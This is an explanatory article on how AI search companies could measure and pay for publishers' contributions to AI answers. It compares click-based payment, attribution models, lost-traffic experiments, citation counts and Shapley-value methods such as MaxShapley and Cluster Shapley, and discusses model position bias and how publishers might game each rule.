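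Visits by AI agents raise a similar difficulty, because an agent can open a page that no person chose. Perplexity counts agents' actions separately from human visits. This is sensible, because otherwise its own software would generate some of the clicks it pays for.

### What Perplexity's schemes can tell us

Perplexity's older programme did not pay by the click. According to a Perplexity spokesperson cited in Digiday's *How Perplexity calculates publishers’ share of ad revenue*, when an answer carried an advert, each participating publisher it cited received a percentage of the revenue. A publisher with two cited pages got twice the percentage, up to a cap. Jessica Chan, who runs Perplexity's publisher partnerships, told Digiday that a publisher would get its cut whether its link came first or last. Engadget described the programme differently, as paying publishers according to the traffic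 they lost.

This rule removed placement from the calculation, but the sums were evidently small. Chan said in 2025 that advertising revenue was "not a humongous number yet".

Comet Plus pays partly for visits, but little is public about how it has worked. In Digiday's *How Perplexity's new revenue model works*, Chan said publishers could make "millions" but would not explain how much visits, citations and agents' actions each count. Perplexity also declined to say how many people used Comet. Two publishing executives told Digiday they had not yet met anyone from the company to hear the details.

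A publisher can count its visits from Comet, but without the weights it can't work out how much it should be paid for them. As far as outsiders can tell, Perplexity has therefore given up much of the advantage of paying for something both sides can count.

### The last advert before a sale

Advertisers have a similar problem when a customer sees several adverts before buying something. Many give all the credit to the last one the customer saw or clicked, a rule known as last-touch or last-click attribution. The rule is simple, but it can credit the wrong advert for the sale.

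*Beyond the Last Touch* (Berman, 2018) analyses a mathematical model in which customers may see an advert on two websites and may buy after either one. Suppose 1,000 people see both. The first advert leads 100 of them to buy. The second works half as well because people have already seen the first, so it leads another 50 to buy. Either advert alone would have produced 100 sales.

| | First website | Second website |
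|---|---|---|
| Credit under last-touch | 100 sales | 50 sales |
| Sales lost without this website | 50 | 50 |
| Shapley value | 75 | 75 |

Last-touch gives the first website twice as much credit as the second, although the advertiser would lose the same number of sales by dropping either one. Berman notes that this contradicts the common belief that last-touch favours websites that come late.

In his model, the advertiser then buys too many adverts. It makes less profit than it would by ignoring attribution, unless the less popular website reaches only a small share of customers (always under a third). The Shapley value often does better, but a more accurate rule doesn't guarantee higher profits, because everyone adjusts to the new prices. In some cases both the advertiser and the websites end up worse off.

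The common belief is sometimes right, though. *Causally Driven Incremental Multi Touch Attribution Using a Recurrent Neural Network* (2019) used a statistical model of online shopping to estimate how much adverts in different positions contributed to sales. By its estimate, the last advert a customer clicked deserved at most about 60% of the credit for the sales that advertising caused, not the 100% that last-click would give it. Adverts on the cart and payment pages deserved little, presumably because people who reach those pages have mostly decided to buy. Berman's example assumes that an earlier advert makes the next one less effective. If earlier adverts instead help to persuade people who buy later, last-touch gives those adverts too little credit, much as paying by the click would have given the Associated Press too little credit on Google News.

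Advertisers want sales, and they can count every sale even if last-click attribution credits the wrong advert. An AI company wants to give people useful answers, but a reader who gets one may not click on anything. Paying by the click therefore divides credit badly, as last-click attribution does, and also ignores most of the successes.

Advertisers also have a stronger reason than AI companies to correct their mistakes, since they waste their own money when they credit the wrong advert. An AI company that divides a fixed pool pays the same total whoever receives it. It might eventually suffer if useful publishers closed or withdrew their work, but that could take years.

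### Visits delivered and visits lost

In *A Causal Framework for Digital Attribution*, Vaver and Koehler (2018) complain that marketers often use attribution without clearly stating what they want to measure. The same confusion can arise with clicks on AI answers. Clicks measure very well how many visits an AI company delivers, but they don't measure how many visits its answers prevent.

If a contract promises a publisher 50,000 visits a month, the two sides should count clicks, ideally excluding those made by software. The contract could require the AI company to pay for any shortfall. The company would then save money by sending more readers, whereas under a fixed price per click it saves money by sending fewer.

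Lost traffic is the number of visits a publisher would have had without AI answers, minus the number it had with them. Suppose two publishers each receive 100 clicks, but without AI answers one would have had 110 and the other 300. Paying by the click would give them the same amount, even though one lost 10 visits and the other lost 200.

Even the clicks a source does get may not be extra visits. In an earlier version of his paper, Berman found signs in a large campaign that some websites were getting credit for sales that would have happened without their adverts. He proposed that advertisers make websites run experiments to prove their adverts work. Similarly, someone who clicks on a famous newspaper in an AI answer might have gone to its home page anyway, as many Google News users in Spain evidently would have.

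An AI company could estimate lost traffic with an experiment like Agarwal and Sen's. Suppose a publisher's pages appear in a million searches a month that produce an Overview, and Google hides the Overview in a random 1% of them. The publisher gets 230 clicks from those 10,000 searches, a rate of 2.3%, compared with 1.5% when the Overview is visible. Over the other 990,000 searches, the difference of 0.8 percentage points comes to about 7,900 lost clicks, give or take roughly 1,500.

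Clicks are essential to this estimate, but only because Google can compare them with the number it would have sent without the Overview. The method also works for websites the answer never used, such as the timetable service in the ferry example, as long as they appear in the ordinary results.

The experiment works less well for small sites. If a hobby site appears in 10,000 such searches a month, the Overview would be hidden in only 100 of them, and the site would get perhaps two clicks from those. Google would have to combine data from many months or many similar sites. The experiment would also miss people who stopped using search because they now ask a chatbot, and people who would have discovered a site through search and later returned on their own.

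If Google had to compensate publishers for lost traffic, it would benefit from a low estimate. Publishers would therefore need an independent auditor to check that Google had chosen the searches at random and counted all the clicks.

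## Do other ways of measuring contribution work better?

Clicks miss sources that satisfied the reader, and they depend on where the links are. Other measures should avoid both problems, and publishers should still be able to check them. A company could count how often it fetches a page, count how often its answers cite the page, or estimate what the page added to each answer.

### Counting fetches

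The number of fetches doesn't depend on where links are placed, and publishers can count fetches in their own server logs. But the count is poor evidence of use. Suppose a crawler copies a local paper's list of cancelled sailings once, and the AI company uses that copy in 10,000 answers. On the same day, the crawler checks a news agency's home page every ten minutes and the company uses nothing from it. At Cloudflare's minimum price of $0.001 a fetch, the paper earns a tenth of a cent and the agency earns 14 cents.

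Counting the pages an AI system fetches while it answers a question comes closer to measuring which pages it uses. However, *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues, 2026) points out that not every system fetches pages while answering, and that a system may not use the pages it fetches.

Paying for each page a search returns has the same weakness. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about US home internet service to a small ChatGPT model through its API (the interface that other software uses). On average, the model's searches returned 26 pages per question and its answers cited three. Paying for each page returned would have given most of the money to the uncited pages, although some of them may have contributed nothing.

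### Counting citations

Paying by citation would exclude those 23 pages and pay the cited sources even if the reader never clicked. But it would also exclude any page that the model used without citing it.

Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, tried to measure how often models fail to cite pages they have read. They analysed about 14,000 answers that 11 models with web search gave on LMArena, a site for comparing AI systems, in March and April 2025. For each answer, they compared the pages in the search log with the citations in the text.

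| | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Sonar (Perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median number of pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |

GPT-4o appears to have cited every page it read, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI removed uncited pages from the logs. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages missing from its log. For the other models, the gap between pages read and pages cited may be overstated, because the researchers assumed that every logged page was relevant and the models may not have used some of them.

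The figure for Gemini is now out of date. In summer 2026, Chen and Koudas found no citations in 16% of Gemini's answers and 31% of ChatGPT's. They found none in 96% of Perplexity's answers, but probably only because they counted links in the text, while Perplexity's API also returns its sources in a separate list.

All these figures come from APIs, and ordinary users see more citations. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compared consumer products with APIs on the same 1,140 mental-health prompts. The products gave 14.0 citations per answer and left 7.3% of answers without any, while the APIs gave 9.4 and left 19.8% without any. *Does the Citation Matter?* found that 327 of 3,481 AI Overviews on medical questions cited no source, and that this was more common when the question was long, complex or risky.

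It is harder to find out whether models still read pages without crediting them. In July 2026, Mehri and colleagues looked for uncredited pages in responses from the Perplexity and Gemini APIs and found none, because every page the APIs listed was also credited. That doesn't prove that the models read nothing else. The researchers think the systems produce these lists along with the answer, as a record of what they chose to credit. (They run a company that sells measurements of AI visibility, so they have some interest in showing that the simpler measurements are unreliable.)

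They found that only five of the 604 pages that ChatGPT's consumer version credited appeared among the search results it disclosed. Chen and Koudas, using the API, found all 22,315 cited pages in the lists that ChatGPT's searches had returned. So how much an outsider can check depends on which version they examine. OpenAI presumably knows what its system retrieved, but a publisher can't confirm it.

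A publisher also can't check a citation count by asking the same questions again. When Mehri and colleagues sent identical requests to Google on the same day, two AI Overviews shared only about two-thirds of their cited pages. This variation would matter most to small sites.

Even a complete count would weight all citations equally, so an article cited for the date of the ferry strike would earn as much as the article that supplied the whole list of cancelled sailings.

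### Scoring what each source supports

MaxShapley, the method that Patel and colleagues developed, tries to measure that difference. It needs only the question, the finished answer and the retrieved sources, and it works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into key points, such as the date of the strike and the list of cancelled sailings.
2. The model scores how well each source supports each point, from 0 for no support to 1 for complete support.
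3. Ordinary arithmetic divides the credit for each point among the sources and adds up what each one has earned.

The method defines the value of a set of sources S as:

value of S = sum over all key points of (weight of the point × highest score that any source in S has for it)

A second source adds value on a point only if it supports that point better than the first. The Shapley value is the value a source adds, averaged over every order in which the sources could be added. It usually takes a lot of computing, but here it can be found by splitting each part of the score equally among the sources that reach it. Suppose source A scores 1.0 on a point, B scores 0.7 and C scores 0. A and B both reach 0.7, so they split that part and get 0.35 each. Only A scores above 0.7, so it also gets the remaining 0.3, and C gets nothing.

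The table adds a second point of equal weight, which only C supports.

| Source | Score on point 1 | Credit | Score on point 2 | Credit | Share of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | $38 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | $21 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.70 | $41 |

The division is exact, but it depends on a language model's subjective ratings. C gets less than half the money only because the model rated its support for point 2 as incomplete.

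Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions from three collections, each question with six candidate sources. Two people had marked which sources were relevant to each question. If two were relevant, for example, the researchers checked whether MaxShapley had scored those two highest. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of sources in both sets divided by the number in either. With two relevant sources, matching both scores 1 and matching only one scores a third. The average was 0.88 on MuSiQUE, a set of questions that require combining information from several pages.

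This is a good result, but it shows only that MaxShapley can usually find the relevant sources, not that it gives each one the right amount. The researchers also compared its ranking of the sources with the ranking from a full Shapley calculation. The rankings agreed strongly on two of the collections and moderately on MS MARCO, whose web passages were messier, but comparing rankings doesn't test the amounts either.

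MaxShapley needs much less computation than the full calculation, which requires writing and judging a new answer for every combination of sources. Six sources have 64 combinations, counting the empty one, and ten have 1,024. With six sources and five key points, MaxShapley needs 30 scores, which a model can produce in as few as five requests. On MuSiQUE, it used 5.4% as much text as the full calculation. Patel and colleagues still warn that the cost may be too high for some commercial systems.

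Judging small points also seems more reliable than judging whole answers. In one test, two answers both correctly said the writer Connie May Fowler was a memoirist, but a model scored one 0.3 and the other 1.0 in all ten runs. If a full Shapley calculation relies on such a judge, a source could lose money because of a small difference in wording.

But MaxShapley's results depend on how the model splits the answer into key points. Patel and colleagues normally remove repetitive key points. When they skipped this step in a test with 30 questions from each collection, agreement with the human labels rose from 0.76 to 0.89 on MuSiQUE and fell from 0.78 to 0.73 on MS MARCO. A company would have to choose a procedure for splitting answers, and its choice would change who gets paid.

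### Similar documents and simpler splits

In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) reduce the number of summaries needed by grouping similar documents. Their method, Cluster Shapley, turns each document's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups documents with similar numbers. It then calculates a Shapley value for each group and divides that value equally among the group's members. Eight documents would normally require 255 summaries, one for every combination, but if they form four groups, only 15 are needed.

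The method was tested on Amazon reviews, using 24 products, two questions about each and eight reviews per question. For the same amount of computing, it came closer to the exact Shapley values than standard approximations did.

They also tested two simpler rules. Paying all eight reviews equally produced an average error of more than 150%, and paying according to how closely each review matched the question produced an error of more than 30%. The error for equal payment may be less serious than it sounds, because percentage errors are very large for documents that deserve little. For example, a review due 2% of the money that receives 12.5% has an error of 525%. A language model also judged the summaries, so the "exact" values may contain the kind of error that Patel and colleagues found.

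Still, the comparison shows a weakness in paying by relevance. If five reviews all say that a controller's battery dies quickly, each is highly relevant to a question about the battery, but once one is included, the other four add almost nothing. Cluster Shapley would probably group the five together and divide the group's value among them.

### Position bias inside the model

These methods remove the effect of link placement on readers, but a language model can have its own position bias. It may attend more to some retrieved pages than others because of their order in its input. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models did best when the information they needed was at the beginning or end of a long text.

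Patel and colleagues found position bias in their own method, MaxShapley. On 30 MuSiQUE questions with exactly two relevant sources each, its agreement with the human labels was 0.12 higher when those sources came first than when the order was random. They now shuffle the sources before every request to the model.

Chen and Koudas have better evidence on citations. They gave the models 100 real questions with eight sources each, and varied the order of the sources. The small model behind ChatGPT cited the same source in 60% of answers when the source was listed first and 43% when it was listed last. If sources were paid by citation, a source would earn about 40% more when listed first than when listed last. Gemini's small model had no such bias, and cited a source 57% to 59% of the time in every position.

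This is stronger evidence than the final test in *CITECHOICE*, which found almost no effect. The difference between ChatGPT and Gemini also suggests that position bias is avoidable in language models. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), which had models choose materials from long lists, the bias also varied by model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked almost nothing beyond the first 100 positions, but splitting the list into small batches made the effect much weaker.

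*LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) suggests that models learn to favour early passages partly because the relevant ones often come early in their training data. It also attributes the bias to the way models represent the position of words.

A company can fix this bias more easily than readers' bias. It can shuffle the sources several times, score them each time and average the scores without readers noticing, whereas shuffling links on the screen changes the product they see.

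But fair scoring can't fully correct for bias in how the model wrote the answer. If two sources contain the same fact and the model cites only the earlier one, MaxShapley can still credit both, because it checks whether each source supports the point. If only the last source contains a fact and the model overlooks it, the fact never reaches the answer and the source earns nothing for it.

A source's name can also affect the model. When *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models two conflicting tables, many strongly favoured the table in a particular position, but a preference for one source could override this. Chen and Koudas found that publishers' names made only a small difference when models ranked products. Hiding the names during scoring would still be a sensible precaution.

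### Who else had the same fact?

MaxShapley and Cluster Shapley compare a source only with the other pages retrieved for the same question. Mobius and colleagues consider this comparison too narrow and recommend a central index that records every publisher of each fact. Microsoft, which runs a content marketplace and employs eight of the paper's 15 authors, could benefit if publishers accepted such an index.

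Their software splits every article into short statements, each either a fact about an event or a comment on one. It matches statements that mean the same thing and records which publishers carried each one and when. The language model then writes its answer from these statements and cites the ones it used, so the company can look up whom to pay. Including repeated facts only once also cut the text in the model's input by 54%, though the researchers did not test whether the answers were as good.

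The test used searches about the war between Iran and the United States that people made during one hour on 28 June 2026. The system produced 1,974 answers with at least one citation, drawing on articles from 1,375 publishers. The software found 64,419 distinct statements in the articles, and the average answer cited about 11 of them.

They then compared three ways to divide the money:

- **Equal split:** every publisher that carried a statement gets the same share of its value.
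- **First publication:** the publisher that carried it first gets everything.
- **Indispensability:** the answer is worth nothing unless it is complete, so publishers earn according to how often they supply the last missing piece as sources are added in random order.

Suppose an answer contains two facts. A reported the first fact and B repeated it later, while C alone reported the second.

| Publisher | Equal split | First publication | Indispensability |
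|---|---|---|---|
| A | $25 | $50 | $16.67 |
| B | $25 | $0 | $16.67 |
| C | $50 | $50 | $66.67 |

C does so well under indispensability because no answer is complete without it. C completes the answer in four of the six possible orders.

To see how the rules would work in practice, the researchers classified 137 publishers as premium (established outlets with large newsgathering operations). They calculated the payments twice, once counting only the publishers whose articles the search engine had retrieved for each question, and once counting every publisher in the collection.

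| | Retrieved for the question | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers per cited statement | 1.23 | 22.4 |
| Premium share, equal split | 53.8% | 41.9% |
| Premium share, first publication | 53.4–54.1% | 46.3–49.6% |

Among the retrieved articles, most statements had only one publisher, so the rules gave nearly the same results. Across the whole collection, crediting the first publisher gave premium outlets a share four to eight percentage points larger than splitting credit equally did.

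But the choice of which publishers to compare matters even more than the choice of rule. Under an equal split, counting the whole collection instead of just the retrieved articles takes 12 points away from premium outlets, presumably because many smaller sites had carried the same facts without being retrieved. A company could announce a fair-sounding rule and still move a lot of money through that choice.

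The whole collection may not be the right comparison. Using it shows how easily the company could have found a fact elsewhere, which matters if payment should depend on how replaceable a publisher is. But it would also mean paying publishers whose articles the AI did not use for that answer. A publisher that thinks of payment as a fee for using its work could reasonably object.

### What each rule rewards

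An equal split pays a publisher less for reporting that others copy. On average, 35 publishers carried each cited fact, while fewer than six carried each cited comment. Premium outlets therefore received 48% of the money for comments but 38% of the money for facts. A newspaper might earn more from a columnist's opinion of an attack than from reporting it first.

Crediting first publication fixes this, but 35% of the 1,103 publishers that carried at least one cited statement would have earned nothing. Mobius and colleagues worry that such publishers would have no reason to join. All the extra money for premium outlets went to American ones, whose share rose from 20% to 29%, while the share of premium outlets elsewhere fell slightly.

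The rule also depends on knowing when each article appeared. Only 33% of premium outlets' pages and 58% of other pages had an exact time. Many of the rest had only a date, which the software recorded as midnight, so an afternoon article could appear to predate one published at nine that morning. One specialised information site rose from 95th place under an equal split to fourth under first publication, with 3.7% of the money. The researchers don't believe it broke those stories. They tried four ways of handling missing times, and premium outlets gained under all of them, but an individual publisher would have good reason to dispute its payment.

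Even perfectly accurate publication times would show only who published first. If two newspapers investigated the same story separately and published an hour apart, the second would be paid nothing for its work.

Paying by indispensability gave premium outlets 49.6% of the money, almost exactly the share they got when the researchers paid by first publication using the unadjusted recorded times. But the two rules paid different publishers, and switching from one to the other would move about a third of the money. Under indispensability, a publisher can also lose most of its payment if one other site turns out to have the same fact.

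All these figures come from one heavily covered news story, and a hobby site's subject may have far fewer publishers. The software must also have made mistakes in matching statements. When the researchers added random errors to as many as one in five records, the difference between equal split and first publication hardly changed. Errors that mostly affected one kind of publisher could distort the comparison more, but the researchers had no correctly labelled data to test for that.

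### How publishers could cheat

Each method invites a different kind of manipulation. Under an equal split, if four publishers carry a fact, someone could copy it onto six new sites and collect 60% of its value unless the company notices that the six sites belong to the same person. Paying whoever published first would tempt publishers to backdate articles, although the company could instead use the time when its own crawler first saw each page. Paying for indispensability would reward publishers for wording a common fact so strangely that the software fails to match it with other reports.

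MaxShapley may be open to similar tricks, since a publisher could write pages that earn high scores from the judging model. Patel and colleagues leave resistance to manipulation for future research.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan think secrecy helps because publishers find it hard to exploit a system they can't see. Mobius and colleagues want to let publishers inspect the facts credited to them, the other publishers listed and the times recorded. Both have a point. Publishers can't find mistakes in a secret calculation, but a company could publish the records and still keep some of its fraud checks secret.

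### Choices that measurement can't make

Mobius and colleagues prove that all three of their rules are Shapley values, but the rules differ in what they count as valuable. An equal split counts having a fact, first publication counts having it before anyone else, and indispensability counts only complete answers. A company that promises to pay Shapley values therefore still has to decide what to count as valuable.

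Other rules fall between equal split and indispensability. The researchers set an answer's value at x^α, where x is the fraction of its statements that the sources cover and α is at least 1. Half an answer is worth half as much as a whole one when α is 1, and a quarter as much when α is 2. Changing α from 1 to 2 was enough by itself to raise the premium outlets' share from 41.9% to 45.1%. Measuring the sources can't show which value of α is right, because that depends on what the company or its users think a partial answer is worth.

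Patel and colleagues describe a similar choice about whether to reward confirmation. Under MaxShapley, a second source that supports a point as well as the first adds no value, though a second independent report can make a claim more trustworthy. They suggest an alternative in which t sources that fully support a point are together worth 1 + λ(t − 1), with λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, two sources are worth 1.5 together and earn 0.75 each, instead of 0.5 each under the original rule. The extra credit makes sense for two separate investigations but not for an agency report and a copy of it, and the scores alone don't show which case applies.

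None of these methods pays for what a model learned in training, either. In Chen and Koudas's data, when ChatGPT named a brand that wasn't in the question, 46% of the time none of the cited pages named that brand. The model may have learned about the brand from pages in its training data, and a method that scores only retrieved sources can't credit those pages.

Other ways of measuring contribution also don't determine how much money there should be to share. In Ye and Yoganarasimhan's scheme for subscriptions, a document's payment is β × R × its share of the total value, where R is the revenue and β is the fraction of it that the platform chooses to give to its sources. In Mobius and colleagues' data, one premium outlet's share rose from 0.62% under equal split to 4.70% under first publication. If the pool were $1 million, the outlet would get $47,000 instead of $6,200. If the pool were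 $10,000, it would get $470 under first publication, far less than it would get under equal split from the larger pool.
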